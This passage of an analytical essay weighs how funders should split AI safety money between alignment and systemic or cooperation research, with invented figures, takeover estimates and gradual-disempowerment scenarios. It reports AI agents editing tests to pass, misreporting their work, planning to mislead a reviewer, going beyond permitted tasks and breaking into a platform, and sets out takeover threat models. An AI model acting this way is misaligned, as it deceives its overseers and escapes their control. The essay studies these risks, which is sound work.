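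Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years on its AI governance team. While there, he regularly saw seemingly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to study them. The foundation also paused an open call for governance proposals, partly to free staff to start new projects themselves. Hazell and Coefficient Giving were both trying to attract applicants for grantmaking jobs, so they had some reason to stress the staff shortage. But pausing the call had a real downside, which makes it better evidence of the shortage than a job advertisement.

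Larger grants to groups that already do good work can ease the shortage, but only where there is an organisation to receive the money. Coefficient Giving is already making many larger grants. It has made most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, it agreed to an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, also named staff capacity as a bottleneck some time ago. He said he and his colleagues had been surprised by how few excellent, ready projects they found when they looked for ones they were missing.

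### Dividing attention instead of money

The formula still works when staff time is scarce, but it then divides hours rather than dollars. Suppose a foundation has more money than it can examine proposals for. Each million dollars of alignment grants takes h_A hours of staff time, and each million of systemic grants takes h_S hours. With logarithmic returns, the best systemic share of the hours is the same as the formula's systemic share of the money, 29.5 per cent in the invented example. The new split of the money then follows from how many dollars each hour can move:

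systemic share of money = (k_S / h_S) / (k_A / h_A + k_S / h_S)

Nothing changes if the two kinds of grant take equally long per million dollars, but if systemic grants take twice as long, systemic research should get only about 17 per cent of the money. With current spending at 80 and 20, a dollar of systemic research does 1.67 times as much good as a dollar of alignment research, so for the next grant, an hour does more good on alignment if systemic grants take more than 1.67 times as long per dollar.

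They could well take that long. A grantmaker can direct $160 million to one large alignment organisation, but a young field may need someone to spot a missing project, write a plan and persuade a founder to run it. Hazell calls this active grantmaking and describes it as some of the hardest work in the job. Systemic projects also tend to involve outsiders such as power companies or ministries, and a grantmaker has to learn whether they would use the results.

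Hazell also found that even a week of shallow investigation into an area nobody on the team had examined could turn up exciting opportunities, which suggests that the first hours in a neglected area are unusually valuable. A foundation that has never looked seriously at cooperation research might therefore learn more from a week on it than from another week on alignment proposals. To decide, it would have to compare the value of the next hour in each area, which may differ greatly from the average.

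Staff hours are not fully interchangeable either. Hazell suggests that someone with a background in information security could find projects that other grantmakers would miss. If a foundation hires such a person who would never have become an alignment grantmaker, her work on cyberdefence takes no staff time away from alignment. The projects she funds might still compete with alignment projects for researchers.

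### Whether money will run short anyway

Much more money may be on the way. Anthropic and OpenAI are both planning to list their shares, and Smith reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that donors would give roughly $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their assets annually. That is about 6.5 per cent of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If one-fortieth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

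The estimate depends on stock market listings that had not happened when Berger spoke, and on what the shares turn out to be worth. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, but *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* questions whether founders and employees will honour such pledges. Donors could also put the money in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. Fundraisers for other causes are also seeking the money. Fortune describes a farm animal campaign that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers hold dinners for employees at AI companies. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, treats the excitement as mostly another fashion in fundraising.

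Costs may also rise as funding grows. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top talent, and alignment experiments on large models can use almost any budget. The shortage of grantmakers could ease within a year or two as foundations hire and simplify their procedures. Coefficient Giving's $352 million in grants in a single month suggests this has already begun. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, so even the richest funder has other uses for its money.

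Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If investors lost faith in AI, safety funding could fall at the same time as investment in the industry. If valuations keep climbing, it will probably be because AI is advancing quickly, and the new money will arrive when researchers have the least time to use it. Coefficient Giving cites this lack of time as a reason to spend early, since organisations need months or years to hire and plan whatever their budget. Alignment research already has several organisations that could absorb a sudden increase in funding. In cooperation and forecasting research, a funder who expects the increase may do more good by paying for the first few teams now than by saving for later grants.

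## How likely AI systems are to have misaligned goals, and whether research can change that

In the running example, alignment research gets most of its weight from multiplying two invented figures, a 10 per cent probability of AI takeover and the 5 per cent of that risk that a larger alignment field would remove. A funder who thinks takeover is very likely should still give little to alignment research if she also thinks that no grant can prevent it. People often argue about the two figures as if they were one, treating fear of takeover as itself a reason to fund alignment research.

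The probability of takeover is also a product of several probabilities. AI systems would need to have misaligned goals, act on them by trying to seize control, and succeed. Suppose a funder gives misaligned goals a 50 per cent chance, an attempt a 40 per cent chance if the goals are misaligned, and success a 50 per cent chance if there is an attempt. These figures, also invented, multiply to 10 per cent. Someone who feels certain of misaligned goals can still arrive at 2 per cent if she gives an attempt a 20 per cent chance and its success a 10 per cent chance.

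### Why training might produce misaligned goals

The main argument starts from how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many ways of doing a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score doesn't depend on why the agent behaves as it does.

An agent learning to repair software might be graded on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to repair the software and one that aims to make the tests pass will behave alike as long as the tests are good and the agent can't change them. Both will get the same scores, so training won't favour either one. They will behave differently only when they find that they can edit the tests. If this happens during training and the grader doesn't detect the edits, training will favour the agent that cheats.

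The next step in the argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more money and less risk of interruption. An agent that wants high scores would gain by controlling whatever produces the scores and by stopping people from taking back control.

Paul Christiano makes a version of this argument in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026). He runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He writes that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward.

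Some critics think training works much better than this. In a 2023 debate with Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope said that alignment "has been basically solved" and argued that training data limit what AI systems can do. Shapira replied that an observer of Earth a million years ago could have pointed to fish that swim and beavers that build dams, and would never have guessed that one species would go to the moon. Most of the evidence at the time came from chatbots, and agents that work alone for hours are a harder test of Pope's view.

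Another objection is that misaligned goals, even if AI systems have them, may not lead to takeover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists reasons why an agent that has taken control of its own grader might not take over more. It could collect its reward and stop seeking wider control, it could decide that continuing is too risky, or people could notice while they can still undo the damage. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously and thinks an agent might seek more control to protect what it already has. But he suspects that many people disagree with Christiano on this point because they don't believe such an incident could escalate.

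Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, is fairly relaxed about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he and Shapira debate whether intelligence has a fairly low ceiling and whether existing power structures would prevent a takeover. Both questions are about whether a takeover attempt would succeed, so Casper could be right about them even if misaligned goals are common.

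### What recent misbehaviour says about goals

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

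Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. These accounts give no scores for the failures, so it is difficult to judge how much worse the model was.

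An agent might misreport its work because it wants a high score and expects the false report to earn one. It might also have picked up a habit of confident reporting because graders liked it, without having any further aim. Or it might have lost track of what it did during a long task. All three explanations fit the Astra findings, but only an agent with a lasting aim resembles the one in the takeover argument. Behaviour that persists when the instructions, rewards and setting change would be better evidence of such an aim, especially if the agent gives up part of its score on the task at hand to pursue that aim.

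Written reasoning can narrow down the explanations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve the behaviour of other models, and forbade them to use data from the tests used for scoring. A monitor read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping it would score better by chance. In ten it built training data that copied a test's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans (some agents did more than one). One agent, planning to imitate a test, wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording.

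This agent clearly knew what it was doing, since it planned to deceive a reviewer to get a better score. But its instructions had told it to raise that score, so the record doesn't show that it would want high scores anywhere else. The 2.4 per cent rate could be too low if the monitor missed well-hidden cheating, although Chen and colleagues think their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

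Misbehaviour also spreads in ways that developers don't intend. In 2025, Owain Evans and his team gave a language model narrow extra training, and it began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice (BetaKit, *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*). Evans calls this "emergent misalignment". It suggests that a model's traits are linked, so that training one can change others. The link could be useful as well as dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that training methods which improved agents' results on several tests of the same fault also improved their results on a test they had never seen, whereas gains from methods tuned to one test did not carry over to others.

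None of this amounts to a system trying to seize power. In the closest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, note that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim at a full takeover.

Good test results would also be weak evidence. Cold Takes' *why would ai aim to defeat humanity* argues that an AI system capable of deception would find behaviour that hides the risk, so the warning signs would probably be confusing. Christiano and Wiblin report that penalising agents for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, expects a later kind of AI to be much less friendly than today's models seem. If he is right, funders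 can learn little about the systems that matter most from good behaviour in current models.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 should therefore make sceptics think it more likely that training can produce agents that deceive people to get a good score. It is much weaker evidence about whether such agents would try to take control, or would succeed if they tried.

### Estimates of takeover

In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. He would put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real figure is much lower because he doesn't expect them to move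 that fast. He also said that no quantitative model exists and that any number is a subjective opinion.

His other figures are lower and cover different events. In 2023 he guessed there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, according to Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023). L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports an estimate of the chance of human extinction from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic.

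| Person and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover with many or most people dead | 10 to 20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Above 10% |

Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade. It contrasts him with Gary Marcus, a researcher and author who worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible route to extinction in the near term. Both chose to speak publicly about the risk, and they are not a representative sample of experts.

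Averaging the numbers in the table would mislead a funder because they are estimates of different things. Extinction through takeover can be no more likely than takeover itself, and may be less likely because people could survive a takeover. The coin-flip estimate assumes a policy that Christiano doesn't expect. His 15 per cent covers only three years, and he thinks much of the risk comes later. The formula requires the probability over the whole period the funder cares about, given the policies she expects and today's spending on research.

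Christiano's position could bias him towards either overstating or understating the risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats a remark by the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and one reader of his September statement thought this had softened his tone.

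With the other invented inputs unchanged, the formula turns takeover probabilities into these systemic shares:

| Probability of takeover | Systemic share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 59% |
| 10% | 29.5% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 16% |

Raising the probability from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the systemic share by about 30 points, while raising it from 10 to 50 per cent lowers it by only 14 more. The disagreement between someone like Marcus and someone like Hubinger could therefore affect the split a great deal, and much more than the disagreement between Hubinger and someone who puts the probability at 50 per cent. At high probabilities, takeover accounts for most of the weight given to both fields, so the split depends mainly on how much each can reduce that risk.

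Assuming the invented starting split of 80 and 20, a small funder should give to systemic research if she thinks the probability of takeover is below about 25 per cent, and to alignment research if she thinks it is higher.

### Three cases of difficulty

The estimated share of takeover risk that alignment research removes can change the split just as much. If the funder keeps her estimate of the chance of takeover at 10 per cent but lowers her estimate of the share removed from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, systemic research's share of the budget rises from 29.5 to 57 per cent. It would rise almost as far if she instead lowered the chance of takeover to 1 per cent. Someone who expects little from alignment research and someone who thinks AI systems will be safe without it can therefore divide a budget in nearly the same way.

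Alignment may be easy enough for companies to solve without outside help. They already have a commercial reason to try, and OpenAI gave up a launch over Astra's failures. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the underlying model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If this works, outside grants would have added little. But this approach relies on the same kind of training that Christiano blames for the problem, and it might teach the model to report its work more convincingly instead of more honestly. OpenAI also wrote in a report on misalignment that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

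Alignment may instead be hard but solvable with more research. RLHF is the most encouraging precedent, because it began as research on directing AI systems and made the public release of chatbots possible. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says the method is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break down at some point. Several groups are working on replacements, and he doesn't know which will succeed or when. Outside money helps most in this situation, because another good team might find the method that works.

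The problem may also be too hard to solve on any plausible budget. Christiano puts his centre's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50. A funder can't enter this chance directly in the formula, because it describes one organisation's whole programme rather than the effect of multiplying the field's spending by 2.72. She would also have to estimate how much takeover risk would remain if the programme succeeded.

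### Automated alignment researchers

The study in which Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating mainly tested whether AI can do alignment research. It offers some of the most direct evidence on which case is true. The researchers chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one processor.

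Chen and colleagues measured progress as the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 out of 100 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

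The highest-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and most also appeared in longer simulated conversations. But the methods fell well short of eliminating the faults. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, a selection that favours lucky attempts. In a fairer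 test of human guidance, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

The team also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 training examples, the improved version had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covers only the ten faults.

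The results are evidence against the view that alignment is hopeless, at least for measurable faults. They are less clearly an argument for outside grants. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding processor time. That is less than the $1,200 one researcher would be paid for eight hours at the study's rate. Two of the three authors work at or with Anthropic. A company can easily afford this kind of work and has good reason to do it, so some of this progress doesn't need outside funding.

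Cheaper research doesn't by itself justify a larger or smaller alignment budget. If returns are logarithmic and every dollar buys ten times as much research, the benefit becomes k_A ln(10A), which equals k_A ln(A) plus a constant. The constant is a gain in safety, but the next dollar adds exactly as much as before. The split changes only if automation changes k_A, for example by solving most of the problem or by shortening the time before research is used.

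Grants may do more for the problems that such agents can't measure. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard for people to check. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The developers would train a more capable system, wrongly believing they had aligned it. Geoffrey Irving, the head of Resolution, is a co-author. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have nothing to improve when a fault is too new or too rare for a test, and that faults that emerge only over days of work would slow the search considerably.

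### Combining the cases

A funder rarely knows which case applies, so she has to give each a probability. The figures below are made up, like those in the original example. The last column shows the best share of funding for systemic research if she were certain that case applied.

| Case | Chance of the case | Takeover probability | Share alignment removes | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
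| Easy, companies solve it | 40% | 1% | 0% | 70% |
| Hard, but yields to work | 40% | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Too hard | 20% | 30% | 0% | 82% |

Her overall probability of takeover is still 10 per cent, but 6 of those 10 points come from the case in which alignment research can't help. A larger alignment field would remove 0.36 points of risk, compared with 0.5 in the original example. The best share of funding for systemic research is 36 per cent.

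Evidence that makes takeover seem less likely can either raise or lower the systemic share of the budget. Suppose the automated research in the study by Chen and colleagues persuades her to shift 10 points of probability from "too hard" to "yields to work". Her estimate of the probability of takeover falls from 10 to 7.9 per cent, but the systemic share drops to 30 per cent because alignment now deserves more of the budget. If she instead shifts 10 points from "yields to work" to "easy", takeover also becomes less likely, but the systemic share rises to 40 per cent.

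In the case shown in the bottom row, the three paths add up to a 38 per cent risk. Multiplying systemic spending by 2.72 would reduce that risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the row's 82 per cent should not be read as support for systemic research. A funder who believes alignment is too hard should look beyond both fields, above all at ways to slow AI development, which Christiano also recommends.

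Casper goes further and wants less alignment research. He fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled, and he objects to research that would align superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. In the formula, his view means that alignment research makes gradual failure more likely. If it raised that risk by 1 per cent of its value instead of lowering it by 1 per cent, the systemic share in the original invented example would rise only from 29.5 to 34 per cent. Alignment research would do more harm than good only if a 2.72-fold increase in its funding raised the probability of gradual failure by more than a tenth, from 5 per cent to above 5.5.

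## How much risk is gradual or structural, and whether cooperation research lowers it

In the running example, gradual or structural failure accounts for more than a third of systemic research's weight and less than a tenth of alignment's. The difference comes from invented figures. The example assumes a 5 per cent chance of such a failure, and that a larger systemic field would remove 3 per cent of that chance while a larger alignment field would remove 1 per cent. Casper fears one version of this failure, in which a handful of companies enfeeble the public. In other versions, everyone loses control, including the companies' owners.

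### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today because they depend on people to run. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying to, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because many other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because she earns a living too.

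AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken this second kind of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do the harder ones as well, most people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say. Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on promoting laws and attitudes that make it easier to replace more.

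Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, while growth figures look excellent throughout. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

Christiano told a related story in *What failure looks like* (2019), with more emphasis on measurement. Machine learning is good at improving anything that people can measure over a short period. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, and one way to do that is to discourage people from reporting crimes. For a while officials could spot such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complex, officials would need AI to do this too, and they would have to judge that AI by something easy to measure. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since for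 a while they really would be getting richer.

The second half of Christiano's post describes AI systems that seek influence, behave well while it benefits them, and stop once people could no longer recover from a breakdown. A funder should count this as takeover risk. Christiano presents both halves as what happens if alignment fails, so a funder who shares his fear of a slow failure can conclude that she should fund alignment research.

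The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a less smooth decline. In her account, as summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), moderate harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption accumulate and weaken society until together they cause a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in much the same way, tracing one route from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't pay for basic needs. Most of the remedies on this route come late, in how a society manages the spread of AI and supports people without work, and neither alignment research nor systemic research does much of that.

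### A company that stops checking its AI managers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how such a failure could happen among businesses. In his scenario, technology companies begin to sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all firms automate management.

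The automated firms then trade mostly with one another. Banks are too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to audit. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the firms are working against people's long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

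The table below shows why the firms would automate even if their owners disliked the result. In this example, two rival companies each decide whether people should keep reviewing the AI's large decisions. The payoffs are invented and show what one company gets, counting both profit and the owners' control. The rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
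| Company keeps reviews | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops reviews | 4 | 2 |

The company gains 1 by dropping its reviews, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore drop them and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up, and the ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever company or AI system carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so the easiest way to keep them out of the restaurant may be to change the whole group's mind. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little while the competition continues. Critch thinks it is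 valuable both to build AI systems that care about human survival and to reduce competitive pressure, and that people may need both.

### Would aligned assistants prevent it?

Several readers of Critch's post replied that the AI systems in his story are simply misaligned. They argued that an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board what was happening and would not go on building factories while the shareholders ran out of water. Critch answered that the board would have met regularly with its AI at first, then cut back the meetings to keep up with rivals. He added that the AI might even warn that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, and the board would tell it to carry on. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owner happy day to day while moving further from what she really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

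This dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but it affects the budget. If Christiano is right, alignment research would prevent much of the gradual failure as well as takeover. But if Critch is right, competition could still push companies with excellent alignment tools to give their AI systems instructions that no board would otherwise choose.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the most detailed case that solving alignment would be enough to keep people in power. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and their AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People's spending would then still decide which goods, films and ideas find a market. The few dozen people who run the leading countries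 and AI companies would also have truthful AI assistants to warn them if they were about to lose control. The post rates a world in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That factor of ten is a loose guess, from rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper it discusses. A funder who accepts it and puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 per cent would put this narrow kind of gradual failure at about 1 per cent.

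The risk also depends on how quickly competition would erode people's share of wealth. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income its owner saves, someone who saves 95 per cent when others save 99 still has 69 per cent of her original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Christiano used the same savings rates to argue against Critch's story, with a rougher estimate that the share would halve. On either estimate, looking after people costs an AI-run economy very little. Critch accepted that the cost is small in the long run, but he was more worried about an early period in which one country's most ruthless firms pull ahead a little at a time, never by enough to alarm anyone, and other countries copy them.

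People might also ignore warnings. Heads of government already ignore good advice, and their institutions limit what many of them can do. An assistant built and supervised by an AI company may be unlikely to urge that company's chief executive to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how its own argument could fail if people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and treat warnings from anyone with a more truthful assistant as an insult.

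Defenders of the gradual story sometimes use a simpler model, in which two teams of people and AI systems compete. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives the same order but requires that people stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the first team wins, and its people are no longer in control.

The conclusion can change if the two companies in the table of payoffs meet repeatedly and each keeps its reviews for as long as the other does. A company that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. The agreement holds if each company can see when the other cheats and values each round at least half as much as the one before. If a single round's lead is enough to destroy the rival, there are no later rounds and the agreement collapses. So the two sides disagree partly about whether competition with advanced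 AI will be a long series of rounds or a race with one winner.

Even the critics concede that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. A funder should count this as a gradual failure if she cares about most people's say over their future, but not if she cares only that some people somewhere remain in control. If she counts it, the factor of ten doesn't apply to it. Helping those owners and officials cooperate might make their power more secure, and would do little for everyone else.

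Critch thinks the danger is much greater than these critics do. In the discussion of his post, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures will race each other into human extinction this century by gradually giving up control of their technology. He gave a world takeover by a single system a chance of about 3 per cent at most. Christiano gave no figures in reply, but he thought the pressures in Critch's story were too weak to matter unless aligning each AI with its owner turns out to be hard.

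### Whether markets, governments and the public would correct the drift

Jedlička criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for leaving out people's reactions. Their accounts include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that would slow the decline. People have fought back in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won rules on the use of AI in their 2023 contract dispute. Jedlička also thinks a worldwide and permanent loss of control is less likely than a future in which regions develop differently, because the European Union has strong traditions of job protection and market regulation, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies.

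The history of worker resistance is less reassuring than it looks. Jedlička accepts that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikers have also had power because employers needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Christiano's story already includes popular movements for reform, which aim at the wrong targets, and countries that slow down, which fall behind economically and militarily.

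Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside, perhaps starting before the technology is powerful enough to justify either side's expectations. A funder who finds this convincing should worry more about social upheaval and less about a smooth decline. Such upheaval would still be a structural failure, but better bargaining between AI agents would do little to prevent it.

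Governments could stop the competition between companies. A handful of states control most of the relevant industry, they regulate companies over much smaller dangers, and they have avoided nuclear war. But nuclear war would kill the leaders who started it within hours. A gradual failure looks more like climate change, where the harm builds slowly and each country bears the burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit. Even governments that want to act may do so too slowly, which would also matter for attacks and takeover.

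### Leaving the problem for later

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that researchers should have time to study a gradual process after it starts, when they will understand it much better and have powerful AI to help them, whereas a takeover or a coup may leave no time to respond. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for years, because the systems would either be aligned enough to help fix their own faults or misaligned enough to turn the gradual failure into a takeover.

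This is a good reason to spend less on gradual failure now, as long as people notice it in time and can still reverse it. Both are in doubt if Christiano is right that there may be no clear moment of failure, or if Critch is right that people will depend on the firms by the time they agree. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to measure the loss of human influence, which would make waiting safer. But this work is mostly social science and falls outside systemic research in the narrow sense.

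The formula's time factor suits this path badly, because a gradual failure might take another ten years after transformative AI arrives to become irreversible. If the funder drops the time factor for this path and keeps the other invented inputs, the systemic share rises from 29.5 to 39 per cent, because the formula no longer discounts systemic research as heavily for arriving late. But later funders and far cheaper AI researchers can also use the extra years. If they would do the same work anyway, a grant today adds little, and the funder should lower her estimate of the share of the risk that systemic research removes.

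### What cooperation research could change

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) sorts the field's work into four kinds of problem: understanding others, communication, commitment and institutions. In the table's example, an AI manager that understood its rival would know that the rival would also prefer a world in which both companies keep their reviews, and good communication would let the two confirm this. But neither understanding nor communication would change the outcome in a single round, because each company would still gain 1 by dropping its reviews.

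The companies would choose differently if they could commit to keeping their reviews. Each could promise to keep its reviews as long as the other does, if each could prove, without revealing its plans, that people really were checking the AI's large decisions. A regulator or an industry body could also fine a company for dropping its reviews. With these payoffs, any fine above 1 makes keeping them the better choice whatever the rival does.

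Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide failures between AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, as two delivery robots might if each waits for the other to enter a lift. In a conflict, such as the race to drop reviews, their goals differ and they do worse than they could have done by agreeing. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense, and making agents better at cooperating could also have this effect.

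In Critch's story, the automated firms cooperate well with each other, settling deals quickly and running long supply chains without human help, but the boards that own them have no agreement with one another. Research that helps AI agents negotiate prices could speed up the failure, while research on proving that a company has kept its human reviews might slow it down. Funders need to know which effect a project will have, because the label "cooperative AI" covers both kinds of research. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to work more slowly can look like a cartel.

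Hendrycks considers cooperation research the branch of systemic safety most directly aimed at existential risk. He suggests building reputation systems so that agents can learn whom to trust. One objection he lists to the whole branch is that agents that cooperate more are more closely connected, so a fault in one can spread faster to the rest. He gave cooperation research his lowest mark for tractability because studying many agents acting over many steps was especially difficult when he wrote. Agents now work alone for hours, so this research has probably become easier.

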